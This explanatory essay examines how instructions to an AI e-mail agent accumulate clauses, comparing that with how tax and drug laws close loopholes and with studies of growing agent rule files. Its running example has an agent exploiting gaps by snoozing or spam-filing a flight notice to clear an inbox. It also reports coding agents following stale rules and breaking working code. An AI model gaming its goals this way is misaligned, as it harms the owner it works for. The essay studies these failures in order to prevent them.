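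Changes that began in the customer's organisation cost more on average and were more valuable. The project manager thought that more time or different techniques could have revealed many of the specification changes earlier, but that many of the organisation's changes would have happened anyway. Although this is one manager's judgement after the fact, it suggests that a search for obstacles should concentrate on what people already know but have not written down.

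Gaps are also a more common complaint than changing goals. In 2014 and 2015, representatives of 228 organisations in ten countries chose their five most serious problems with requirements from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, with 109 votes (48%). Moving targets, such as changing goals, received 76 (33%). But 51% of those who chose moving targets said the problem had been a major cause of project failure, compared with 39% of those who chose incomplete requirements. These are opinions, and a team may be more willing to blame a customer for changing their mind than to admit that it forgot to ask.

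### Asking a language model what is missing

Obstacle analysis requires domain knowledge, and language models have a great deal of general knowledge. *ReqBrain* (2025) describes a model trained to write software requirements for professional teams. The model is meant to suggest requirements that are consistent with an existing specification but missing from it.

A useful test has to measure both how many of the real gaps the model finds and how many of its suggestions are worth adopting. A model could find many of the real gaps by proposing hundreds of requirements, but somebody would have to read them all, and the owner might accept so many that the agent becomes less likely to follow each one.

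A general-purpose model will probably find common gaps more easily than personal ones, as the automatic prompt improver did with the novices' games. For an inbox, it may identify deleted mail and wrongly filtered spam as obstacles. It is less likely to suggest that this owner never looks in the archive, unless the owner tells it how they read their mail. The owner can test a suggested obstacle with made-up messages before adding a clause.

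## How legislators close loopholes

Requirements engineers mostly have to anticipate accidents, but legislators also face people who search the law for gaps. When someone exploits a gap, the legislature can ban the specific scheme they used, a defined class of schemes that includes it, or anything that defeats the law's purpose. An owner whose agent has snoozed a flight notice can correct the agent's goal in the same three ways.

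| Response | For the inbox | In law |
|---|---|---|
| Name the device | Do not snooze unopened mail. | A ban on one drug |
| Define a class | Do not move unopened mail out of the inbox. | A ban on every drug with a similar chemical structure |
| Forbid whatever defeats the purpose | Do nothing that would keep me from seeing my mail in time. | A rule that cancels the benefit of any transfer aimed at avoiding a tax |

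People can easily tell whether they are breaking a ban on a named device, but such a ban covers very little. A ban on a whole class of devices covers more, though the drafter must find a feature that the bad cases share and the good ones lack. A purpose clause can cover devices that nobody has thought of yet, but people can't be sure in advance what it forbids, and whoever applies it has a lot of discretion.

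Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Legislators do this for a rule before anyone acts, while a court does it for a standard afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use because everyone who wants to obey it has to guess what a court would decide.

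A rule is thus more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a precise clause takes the inbox owner 30 minutes longer to write than "use common sense", but saves 15 seconds of checking for each doubtful message. The owner recovers the extra 30 minutes after 120 such messages.

Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. A rule can be short or very long, and courts can build up many fine distinctions under a standard. Replacing a list with a general phrase may therefore just leave the people who apply it to draw the distinctions.

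The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Exceptions" (University of Chicago Law Review, 1991) that some exceptions are only a matter of wording. In his view, drafters often need an exception because the language has no word for exactly the cases they want to cover. For example, "archive all mail except unread mail" and "archive read mail" are the same instruction, but only the first contains an exception. The number of exceptions in an instruction is therefore a poor measure of how complicated the owner's wishes are.

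But better vocabulary may not be enough to finish the list of exceptions. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can state all the exceptions to a legal rule. If Hart is right, a drafter can reword the exceptions known today but will still meet new ones.

### Moving a company's tax home

In a corporate inversion, an American company gets a foreign parent company, often without moving its headquarters or staff. Until 2018, the United States taxed American companies on their worldwide income, though they could put off the tax on most foreign profits until they brought the money home. It taxed foreign companies only on what they earned in the United States.

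The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) dates the first inversion to 1983, when the engineering company McDermott moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. It counts 60 inversions up to 2015. Among companies that were profitable before and after the move, average worldwide tax fell from 29% of earnings to 18% within a year.

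Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers*, a report for Congress, trace the methods that companies used and the government's responses.

| What companies did | How the government responded |
|---|---|
| Merged with a foreign subsidiary they had just set up, often in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands | October 2004: Congress taxed the new parent as American if the old owners still held 80% or more |
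| Used an exemption for companies with substantial business in the new country | June 2012: the Treasury required 25% of the group's business to be there |
| Merged with a smaller foreign company and adjusted the sizes of the two to get below 80% | September 2014: the Treasury disregarded several of these adjustments |
| Put the merged company's parent in a third country with low taxes | November 2015: the Treasury left the foreign partner's shares out of the calculation |
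| Merged with a foreign company that had grown by buying American ones | April 2016: the Treasury left out shares from purchases in the previous 36 months |

The 2004 law is section 7874 of the tax code, under the heading *Rules relating to expatriated entities and their foreign parents*. It depends on this fraction:

ownership fraction = shares in the new parent that the American company's former owners received for their old shares / all shares in the new parent.

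If the fraction is at least 80%, the new parent counts as an American company. Between 60% and 80%, it counts as foreign, but the group loses some of the tax benefits of the move. Section 7874 doesn't apply if the fraction is below 60% or if the group has "substantial business activities" in the new country. Congress didn't define that term.

The Treasury, the US finance ministry, changed its definition of that term twice. Its 2006 regulations treated 10% of the group's business as enough. According to the Federal Register, the official journal of US regulations, the Treasury replaced this rule in 2009 with a standard that considered all the facts and circumstances, then returned to a rule in 2012 with a fixed threshold of 25%. The US tax agency, the IRS, explained that a fixed threshold would give companies more certainty and be easier to administer. By then at least three companies, Aon,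 ENSCO and Rowan, had used the exemption to move to the United Kingdom.

Companies could still merge with a smaller foreign company. To bring the American shareholders' stake in the combined company below 80%, the foreign partner had to be more than a quarter of the American company's size. When the manufacturer Eaton merged with the Irish company Cooper in 2012, Eaton's shareholders were expected to hold 73% of the combined company.

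Companies could make a foreign partner that was too small look bigger on paper. Suppose an American company worth 100 merges with a foreign one worth 27, and 15 of that 27 is money in the bank. The American company's shareholders end up with 100/127, or 79%, of the merged company. The September 2014 notice disregarded such passive assets if they made up more than half of the foreign company's value. Without the 15, the fraction is 100/112, or 89%, and the new parent counts as American. The notice also stopped American companies from shrinking themselves with unusually large dividends just before a merger.

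### The patch that stopped Pfizer

In November 2015, four days after the Treasury's second notice, the drug company Pfizer announced a merger with Allergan, an Irish company. Pfizer's shareholders would hold 56% of the new company, so section 7874 would not apply. Allergan was large enough to keep their share that low partly because of a series of earlier mergers with American companies.

In a simplified example of such a series, a foreign company worth 30 issues shares to buy an American one worth 40. The American owners get 40/70 of the enlarged company, or 57%, which is below the limit. The company is now worth 70 and can merge with an American company worth 100, whose owners get 100/170, or 59%. Without the earlier purchase, they would have had 100/130, or 77%.

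The Treasury responded with the IRS's *Inversions and Related Transactions* (2016), which left out of the fraction any shares that a foreign company had issued to buy American companies in the 36 months before it signed the new deal. In the example, this brings the fraction back to 77%. A campaign group estimated that the change would raise Pfizer's figure from 56% to about 70%, which means leaving out roughly 20 of every 100 shares. Pfizer withdrew two days after the Treasury issued the regulations.

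Congress included a purpose clause in section 7874 from the start. It requires officials to disregard any transfer of property that is part of a plan with "a principal purpose" of avoiding the section. But to use this clause, officials have to establish what the plan was. The new limit on earlier purchases uses a fixed period of 36 months instead, and the IRS explained that it should apply whether or not anyone could show that the company had planned the later merger at the time.

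People also disagreed about how far the purpose clause reached. The Tax Adviser, a magazine for tax professionals, argued that the clause should give way when it conflicts with other sections of the tax code, unless Congress expressly provides otherwise.

The patches needed exceptions of their own. Someone pointed out to the Treasury that a foreign company with only cash might buy an American company, paying mostly in cash and adding a few of its own shares. The rule on passive assets would then disregard all the foreign company's other shares and put the ownership fraction at 100%, although the American company's former owners held almost none of the foreign company. The Treasury added an exception for cases where those owners held less than 5%.

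Rules written in response to a particular deal can also seem unfair. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Treasury Guidance on Corporate Inversions* (2016) says that the limit on earlier purchases appeared to target a single merger. The companies had designed the merger to comply with the earlier notices and had signed a binding agreement before the Treasury changed the rules without warning.

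### Why the moves slowed

The September 2014 notice did not immediately reduce the number of inversions. Companies completed only four of the ten inversions they had announced earlier that year, though some of the others failed for unrelated reasons. Pfizer and the British company AstraZeneca, for example, could not agree on terms for an earlier merger. But according to the Congressional Budget Office, companies proposed at least 14 more inversions between the notice and January 2017, and completed 11 of them by the end of 2016. Seven companies inverted in 2015, matching the record set in 2012. Companies that planned a deal after the notice could design it to comply.

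The largest inversions, however, seem to have mostly stopped before Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% in December 2017. The ten companies that announced inversions before the notice in 2014 had about $300 billion in assets, more than all 48 companies that had inverted in the previous 20 years. Many of the largest cancelled or delayed their plans. Irish acquisitions of American companies, a total that includes ordinary takeovers, fell from $176 billion in 2015 to $35 billion in 2016 and $7 billion in 2017.

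Marples and Gravelle conclude that the regulations were an important cause. Other factors probably contributed too. Pfizer's chief executive said in 2017 that large deals were waiting for tax reform, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens kept its American tax residence in 2014 partly because of public pressure. Nobody can count the mergers that companies considered but never announced.

Some of the government's later measures made inverting less profitable rather than blocking another way to do it. After an inversion, the foreign parent could lend money to the American company, and the interest that company paid lowered its taxable income in the United States. In 2016 the Treasury began to treat some of these loans as shares, which removed the deduction. The 2017 law also imposed a 35% tax on the accumulated foreign profits of any company that inverted in the next ten years, while other companies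 paid 15.5% or less. This resembles changing an e-mail agent's scoring so that the agent no longer gains much by hiding a message.

Foreign companies bought three of the six companies that had cancelled their inversions in 2014, an outcome the government liked even less than inversion. The tax effect is similar, but a foreign takeover is more likely to move jobs and investment out of the country. The inbox owner's ban on snoozing also led to a worse result, because the agent marked the flight notice as spam instead.

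### From named drugs to a general ban

People who make and sell new drugs can also move to the nearest unblocked strategy. The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls a list of drugs, but a chemist can slightly alter a listed molecule to get a legal drug with similar effects. So ministers have added generic definitions, which cover a core chemical structure and a range of variations on it.

Generic definitions, which ban a whole class of chemicals, left gaps too. In April 2010 the UK banned mephedrone, a popular stimulant, together with a class of related chemicals. Sellers then promoted naphyrone, which fell just outside the definition, and ministers banned it in July. Ministers had introduced a generic definition of synthetic cannabinoids, drugs that imitate cannabis, in 2009, and they widened it in 2013 and 2016. The 2016 version also covered compounds that medical researchers used, so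 ministers narrowed it in 2019.

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 instead bans producing or supplying, for human consumption, almost anything that affects the mind by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The ban, in force since 26 May 2016, applies regardless of a substance's chemical structure or how harmful it is. Mike Penning, the policing minister, promised in 2015 that it would end the "game of cat and mouse" with drug makers, according to Left Foot Forward (2018), a left-wing news site.

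A ban this broad would cover coffee, so Parliament added exemptions, including medicines, tobacco, alcohol, caffeine and drugs already controlled under the 1971 law. This fits Schauer's point about vocabulary, because English has no word for mind-altering substances that excludes the socially accepted ones.

People then looked for gaps in the exemptions. Defendants accused of supplying nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, for recreation argued that it was exempt because doctors use it as a medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 2017 because the defendants had not supplied the gas for medical use. In 2023 ministers added nitrous oxide to the 1971 list of named drugs anyway. A government answer published by Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business, confirms that ministers can still move a drug from the general ban to the list after expert advice on its harms.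 The general ban has therefore supplemented the list without replacing it.

Parliament required the government to review the Act after 30 months. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found mixed results. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Sales of ‘legal highs’ move to streets following head shop closures* reports that open sales in shops had largely ended, but street dealers were selling stronger drugs at higher prices. New substances continued to appear, and the UK remained one of Europe's leading sources of them on the dark web.

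People drew different conclusions from the same review. UNODC, the United Nations drugs office, judged that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. It noted that use of new drugs had fallen considerably among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24, but remained high among prisoners and homeless people. *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), by the drug reform campaign group Transform, said the Act had failed to meet many of its goals and pointed out that use had not fallen among children. The fall among adults came after the ban, but comparing use over time can't show how much of the fall the ban caused.

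New drugs have continued to appear in the rest of Europe too. By the end of 2024, the European Union's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 of them, including 47 first reported that year. The British ban doesn't apply there, so these figures are little evidence of its effect, but they show how quickly a list of named drugs would have to grow.

### A general rule against tax abuse

In the Finance Act 2013, Parliament introduced the UK's general anti-abuse rule, which is closer to a pure purpose clause. The rule applies to abusive arrangements that have a tax advantage as one of their main purposes. An arrangement is abusive if it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" under the relevant tax laws, given all the circumstances.

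The repeated "reasonable" protects taxpayers because even if a judge finds a scheme unreasonable, the rule doesn't apply if another person could reasonably defend it. To decide this, the judge considers whether the result fits the policy behind the tax law, whether the scheme involves contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it was designed to exploit a shortcoming in the law. An e-mail agent that snoozed the same flight notice every evening to clear the inbox would probably fail such a test.

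The procedure limits the tax authority's discretion. The authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion before it applies the rule, and a court must take that opinion into account. Since 2016, taxpayers who lose a tax advantage under the rule have faced a penalty of 60% of that advantage.

In its first published opinion, in 2017, the panel found that a company's scheme to reward its employees with gold bullion was unreasonable. It has sided with the tax authority in most of its later opinions. The rule's wider effect is hard to measure, because it may have worked mainly by deterring people from trying schemes. In 2014 Parliament also let the tax authority collect disputed tax up front from people who used certain schemes, so any decline in avoidance may have several causes. Parliament has continued to pass measures against particular schemes.

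### Whether every law must have loopholes

*A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), an essay by the legal scholar Leo Katz, argues that most loopholes result from the need to weigh several considerations at once, and have nothing to do with rules being too broad or too narrow. Most people think instead that a loophole exists because the words of a law don't quite match its purpose, in which case better drafting should reduce the number of loopholes.

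In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Katz gives two examples that the usual explanation of loopholes doesn't cover. People have found loopholes in the laws of dictators, who could have ignored the wording and enforced the purpose. He also feels better about misleading someone than about lying outright, even when no law is involved.

Katz's own explanation comes from voting theory. Voters as a group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter has a consistent ranking. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, Katz treats the considerations behind a legal decision as if they were voters. In an invented example, the inbox agent can archive a flight notice, leave it in the inbox, or text the owner and archive it once they reply. The owner cares equally about three things.

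| What the owner cares about | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the notice in time | Text | Leave | Archive |
| Interfering as little as possible | Leave | Archive | Text |
| Clearing the inbox | Archive | Text | Leave |

Two of the three considerations favor texting over leaving the notice where it is, two favor leaving it over archiving it, and two favor archiving it over texting. An agent that wants to archive the notice can therefore compare texting with leaving first, rule out leaving, then compare texting with archiving and archive the notice. The owner's priorities support each step, but the agent would have left the notice in place if it had compared archiving directly with leaving.

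Kenneth Arrow, an economist, proved that this problem is very general. With at least three options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three further conditions:

1. If everyone prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
2. The order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
3. No single person's ranking always decides the result.

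Katz argues that legal rules are like voting rules, and that a lawyer who finds a loophole is like a politician who arranges the order of votes to get the result they want. He thinks neither deserves criticism. Katz and Sandroni (2022) support his argument in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, where they prove that, under their definitions, people can manipulate every reasonable legal system without lying or breaking the law, and that rules against evasion can have only limited success.

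The owner can escape the cycle by measuring how much each consideration matters. If the owner scores every option on each of the three considerations and adds up the scores, the totals always produce a consistent order. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rankings, which don't show strength of preference. But someone has to choose the numbers, and even experts often get them wrong when they write reward functions. Courts would also have to put considerations such as privacy and safety on a common scale.

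The usual explanation also fits much of the history of inversions. Congress treated a large share of old owners in the new company as a sign that the company hadn't really moved, and companies found ways to lower that share without moving much else. Counting a foreign partner's bank deposits lowered it, though the deposits had little to do with where the company did business. This was an ordinary mismatch between a measure and its purpose, and the Treasury could correct it by leaving the deposits out of the calculation. Katz may be right that some loopholes would survive perfect drafting, but he doesn't show how many of today's loopholes are of that kind.

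Other doubts about Katz's theory concern motives and morals. Overcoming Bias' *More Random Hypocrisy* groups it with explanations that treat hypocrisy as mainly an accident. Its author had criticised such explanations before. Legislators may also leave some loopholes on purpose, for example to benefit their supporters. And even if loopholes are unavoidable, people who use them may still be to blame. Lawyers and academics still disagree strongly about that, according to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), a blog that explains Katz's theory.

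### How an agent differs from a taxpayer

The history of tax law is most useful as a guide to agents that search hard for ways to score well. Reinforcement learning can encourage such searching, and language models have already rediscovered legal strategies that later amendments blocked. An agent that didn't think of the flight notice wasn't looking for a loophole, so a plain correction may be enough.

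Purpose clauses work differently for an agent because no court interprets them. If a company and the tax authority disagree about what a clause forbids, a judge decides, and the company must accept the ruling. When an owner writes "do nothing that would keep me from seeing my mail in time", the agent itself decides what that covers. The owner could have a second model review doubtful actions first, much as the tax authority consults its panel, or tell the agent to ask about them. Either would leave less of the interpretation to the agent, but a second model might overlook the same problems as the first.

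Penalties also have less force on an agent. A company that risks losing its tax advantage and paying an extra 60% has a reason to stay well away from the limit, but an agent has no money to lose. A threat in its instructions can change its behaviour, as the warning about disqualification did in one small test of a coding agent. However, a penalty reliably changes an agent's incentives only if it affects the score that the agent was trained on or is trying to maximise.

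Legislators can sometimes make a fix retroactive. Congress passed section 7874 in October 2004, but made it cover inversions completed after 4 March 2003. According to the Congressional Budget Office, inversions slowed in 2003 because companies expected the law to be retroactive. Congress could do this because the government could still collect the tax. Criminal law generally can't apply retroactively, so a seller can't be punished for having sold a new drug before it was banned. An inbox owner can move an archived message back, but adding a clause to the agent's goal won't undo a letter already sent to the landlord or a missed flight.

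The owner has one advantage over the tax authority. Before the agent starts work, the owner can ask it how it could follow the instruction and still produce a result they would hate, whereas a company's advisers have every reason to keep a loophole to themselves.

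## Why clauses accumulate and are rarely removed

By version 5, the inbox owner has added four clauses and deleted none. Developers who maintain prompts on GitHub similarly add nearly four instructions for each one they remove. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed individual instructions through the history of rule files in 1,867 public GitHub projects to find out how long each one lasts and what leads to its removal. The people who edit such files are mostly software developers, sometimes with help from coding agents.

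### What happened to 247,694 instructions

A program split every saved version of a file into single instructions and looked for each one in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. This traced the history of 247,694 instructions. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled, rising by 226%. Excluding complete rewrites, each revision added a net 4.7 instructions. Individual instructions became only slightly longer.

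Growth varied widely around the average. The median file grew by only about 19%, and 26.6% of the projects with more than one version ended with fewer instructions than they started with. A minority of fast-growing files therefore accounts for much of the tripling. In the final versions, the median file held 39 instructions, and one file in ten held about 131 or more.

Most instructions that disappeared did so in bulk.

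| How the instruction disappeared | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a wholesale rewrite | 84,233 | 67.2% |
| In a smaller edit | 40,355 | 32.2% |
| In a move to another file | 682 | 0.5% |

Chakrabarti counted a revision as a wholesale rewrite if it removed at least three quarters of the instructions in a file that had five or more. The median rewrite removed 52 instructions and added 12, and almost a third of rewrites left the file empty. Developers rarely explained why. In the messages they saved with these rewrites, they mentioned that the file was too long only 5% of the time and never mentioned that it had stopped working.

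Files start growing again after a rewrite. Chakrabarti could follow 52 files for ten revisions before and after their first rewrite. The files grew by 2.8% per revision before the rewrite, which cut them by 73.1%, and by 4.8% per revision afterward. But because the files were much smaller by then, the higher rate added fewer instructions. For every 100 instructions it held just before the rewrite, the median file had gained about 21 in the revisions leading up to it and gained about 12 in the ten that followed. The increase in growth rate also disappeared under one of the three definitions of a rewrite that Chakrabarti tried.

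Some of the text added after a rewrite repairs damage the rewrite caused. When developers added an instruction that resembled one the file used to contain, 60% of the time they were restoring something a rewrite had removed.

### Why deleting costs more than adding

According to Chakrabarti, clauses accumulate because people forget why they wrote them. When the inbox owner adds a clause about flight notices, the missed flight is fresh in their mind and the clause takes a minute to write. A year later they may find the clause puzzling, but they can't be sure it is useless. The harm from keeping it is small and hard to see, while deleting it might lead to another missed flight.

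The owner could delete a clause and see what happens, but this test can mislead them when clauses overlap. If the instruction contains both "do not archive anything I have not opened" and "leave anything from my airline in the inbox", the owner can delete either one and still see every flight notice. Each clause therefore looks unnecessary on its own, but if the owner deletes both, the agent will start archiving unopened flight notices again.

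The owner would have to test every combination of clauses to be certain of finding the smallest set that works. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n clauses, which is 32 for five clauses and about 550 billion for the 39 instructions in the median file. An owner who knows why they added a clause can instead check whether the reason still applies.

Deleting one clause at a time takes only one test per clause, far fewer tests than trying every combination, though it may not find the shortest version. The larger obstacle is that testing for a rare failure, such as an archived flight notice, takes about 3,000 messages.

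### From forgetting to endless growth

The deletion hazard is the chance that the next revision removes an instruction that has survived so far. Chakrabarti left out wholesale rewrites, because nobody judges single instructions in them, and modelled the hazard for an instruction that is a revisions old as

h(a) = s × e^(−ba).

Here s is the chance that the instruction is superfluous and the person editing the file can confirm it, and e^(−ba) is the chance that this person can still recover the reason for the instruction. The estimates were s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, so the chance of recovering the reason halves every 3.1 revisions.

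The share of instructions that survive to age a is

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)).

If people add A instructions per revision, the expected size of the file after t revisions is the sum of the survivors of every age:

E|D_t| = A × (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t − 1)).

Whether the file ever stops growing depends on whether S(a) falls to zero. With a geometric decline, each hazard is a fixed fraction of the one before, so all the hazards together have a finite sum:

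0.072 × (e^(−0.222) + e^(−0.444) + e^(−0.666) + …) ≈ 0.29.

The chance that anyone ever deletes an instruction can't be greater than the sum of the chances at each revision. At most 29% of instructions are therefore ever deleted, and at least 71% stay. Multiplying out the exact product gives S = 0.745. The general result is

E|D_t| = A S t + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an amount that stays limited however large t becomes. It comes from young instructions that people will still delete but haven't yet, and with these estimates it approaches 1.2 × A.

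The table applies this to an owner who adds one clause per revision. For comparison, it includes an owner who deletes each clause with a constant 3% chance per revision, which is close to the best constant estimate for the same files.

| Revisions | Clauses left, constant hazard of 3% | Clauses left, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 50 | 26 | 38 |
| 100 | 32 | 76 |
| 500 | 33 | 374 |

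After ten revisions, the two owners have instructions of the same length. With the constant deletion hazard, the instruction never grows far past 33 clauses, because at about that length deletions balance additions. With the falling hazard, three quarters of the clauses the owner writes are never deleted.

"For good" is an extrapolation, since the estimated decline in the hazard covers only instructions up to 50 revisions old. If the hazard levelled off at even 0.1% per revision, people would eventually delete every instruction, and the file would stop growing at around 750 clauses. An owner would hardly notice the difference, but the claim of growth without limit requires the hazard to fall to zero. In real files, rewrites interrupt the growth long before the file gets that long.

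### Other reasons why old instructions might survive

A falling hazard fits the idea that people forget their reasons, but it could have other causes. Chakrabarti tested four.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements go out of date. | Old instructions are more likely to go. | The hazard fell with age. |
| The project moves on to other concerns. | Old instructions are more likely to go, whoever is editing. | The hazard fell, and authors deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people did. |
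| Weak instructions go early and leave the strong ones. | The hazard falls along a particular curve. | That curve fitted worse than a constant hazard. |
| People spread a fixed effort over a longer and longer file. | The number of deletions stays the same as the file grows. | A file twice as long had about 67% more deletions. |

The evidence against the first two is fairly strong. However, an instruction can go out of date without anyone noticing, and developers may feel freer to delete their own lines than a colleague's. Some of the decline may occur because people spread their effort over a longer file, since deletions would have doubled if they gave each instruction the same attention. But the deletion hazard still fell with age when Chakrabarti compared files of similar size.

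It is harder to dismiss the idea that if people quickly delete the clauses that don't work, the old ones that remain are mostly worth keeping. This explanation doesn't depend on people forgetting anything. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, its curve scored −0.48 and the geometric curve scored 0.82. With a second method of estimation, however, the scores were much closer, at 0.54 and 0.66.

The prediction of endless growth also depends on the exact shape of the decline. If the hazard fell more slowly, in proportion to a power of age, the file would still level off eventually. That curve came second, with a score of 0.29. The geometric curve also fitted best under each of the other cut-offs that Chakrabarti tried, but this result only compares curves, and observing files can't prove that forgetting is the cause.

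### Keeping the reason next to the clause

If forgotten reasons are the problem, writing them down should help. Programmers do this with comments, which are notes in a program that the computer ignores. The inbox owner could attach one to the airline clause: "Added in March after I missed a flight change. Delete if the airline starts texting me." Few people do this in rule files, where only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". Files that had ever contained such a phrase went through 33% fewer wholesale rewrites than others of the same size and age. The explanations may not have caused this difference, since careful developers may both explain their rules and prune them.

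To test the effect directly, Chakrabarti built tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as the number of sentences in an answer. One language model wrote answers by following a prompt, and a second maintained the prompt without access to the original instructions. After each round, the second model received a vague complaint, such as that the answer had the wrong number of sentences, and could add or delete instructions in the prompt. It had no record of earlier rounds except the prompt. In one version of the experiment, it could also leave comments for later rounds, and these were not shown to the first model.

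The table shows the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks. Excess size is how much longer the prompt was than the original instructions, which averaged 2.2 per task.

| What the maintaining model could read | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Hidden requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments unrelated to the task | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Its predecessors' comments | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

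Comments removed nearly all the excess without lowering compliance. But compliance was still only 44.0%, compared with 85.6% for the original instructions and 22.2% for an empty prompt. Comments helped the model discard instructions that weren't working, but didn't help it find the right ones.

The content of the comments made a large difference. The successful ones recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would disprove the guess, and which guesses had already failed. When the model instead wrote a free-form account of its strategy, the prompts ended up almost as long as with no comments. A note like "important for flights" may therefore not help the inbox owner much.

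These tasks were also much simpler than the owner's. Each had two or three fixed requirements, and the model got feedback every round. None included anything like a clause that matters only twice a year. Stronger models gained more from comments but also wrote much longer prompts. In a run of 15 rounds without comments, Claude Opus 5's prompts were 572% longer than necessary. Comments cut that excess by 351 percentage points, which still left the prompts more than three times as long as necessary.

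A small test on real rule files was closer to everyday work. For each of 11 projects, a model read the history up to a wholesale rewrite of the rule file and reconstructed the reason for each instruction. Another model then pruned the old file, with or without those reasons. Two more models judged how well a coding agent followed the instructions that the project had kept.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Compliance |
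|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without reasons | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with reasons | 92.4 | 44.2% |

With the reasons, the model deleted more and did less damage, but the gain over leaving the file alone was only about two points on 11 files. The reasons seem to help mainly by preventing bad cuts. Chakrabarti still recommends that a person approve deletions and that instructions that matter for safety be exempt, because a model could remove a clause that was there for a real reason.

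### Whether rules breed rules in organisations

Forgotten reasons are only one possible cause of growth, and organisations have accumulated written rules for much longer than programmers have. Schulz (1998) found that a large American research university made new rules more slowly as the number of existing rules rose. He argues that existing rules already cover many of the problems that come up, so fewer situations seem to call for a new one. The total can keep growing, but at a decreasing rate.

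In Chakrabarti's formula, this would mean that A falls as the file gets longer, but rule files twice as long received about 10% more additions per revision, perhaps because long files belong to busy projects. Each time the number of versions doubled, the share of additions that resembled nothing the file had ever held fell by 5.9 percentage points. Developers were increasingly writing down things that the file already covered or had once covered.

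Research on Dutch law suggests that rules can also lead to more rules. Van Witteloostuijn and de Jong (2010), in *Ecology of national rule birth*, examined what drove the creation of rules in Dutch higher education law between 1960 and 2004. Their earlier paper, *Changing national rules* (2008), found that processes within the body of rules, including the number of existing rules, predicted amendments in the same field more reliably than the characteristics of ministers or cabinets did. Van Hal's thesis on European law, *Investigating drivers of the EU rule stock*, cites both papers as evidence that rules produce more rules. Kaufmann and van Witteloostuijn (2012), in *The Ecology of EU Competition Law*, similarly found that the European Union's competition rules grew by more than outside pressures could explain.

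Van Hal puts Jennings, Schulz and colleagues (2005), *Weber and Legal Rule Evolution*, in the same group, but the regional water law they studied became shorter overall over 90 years. It repeatedly expanded gradually, mostly through revisions of existing sections, and then shrank quickly. Court rulings and shocks such as wars drove the expansion. The pattern resembles the growth and rewriting of rule files, except that each collapse removed more than the preceding growth had added.

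These studies measure different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A university can write fewer new rules each year while its total rises, and a law can grow through amendments without gaining a section. Organisations often amend their rules. Osadchiy's *The Dynamics of Formal Organization* cites research on a German bank that changed its 246 personnel rules 655 times in 18 years. Developers mostly add new lines to their rule files instead, which may be one reason the files get long.

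Governments also keep old rules for reasons unrelated to memory. According to *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations* (Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, 2023), a policy gains supporters over time, who make it harder for politicians to abolish. *How Politics Shapes the Growth of Rules* (Jakobsen and Mortensen, 2014) found that party ideology and the political agenda also affect the growth of rules in Danish law. A clause in a private inbox instruction has no such supporters, but one in a shared rule file might if the colleague who wrote it still cares about it.

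### Clauses that nobody updates

Many rule files don't grow much because hardly anyone edits them. Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, examined changes to 448 instruction files in 283 GitHub projects. They found that 40.4% of the files had only one recorded change and that the typical file had a single contributor. These figures underestimate the real activity, since the data covered only changes that coding agents had submitted for review.

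When people or agents did change a file, they mostly added to it. Shanto and colleagues sorted the headings that appeared or disappeared into 16 subjects. Additions outnumbered deletions in every subject, and by 4,297 to 1,099 overall. In files for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, 48.2% of updates came within two weeks of an agent's work failing or needing heavy review. This timing is consistent with the updates being patches, but it doesn't prove that the failures caused them.

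A clause that nobody revisits can become false while it stays in force. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives an example from the software company Supabase. For 13 days after the company's dashboard moved to version 19 of a programming library, an instruction file for agents still listed version 18 and included an instruction to avoid the newer style.

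Xu and Wu built 40 small projects to see what agents do in such cases. In each project, the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

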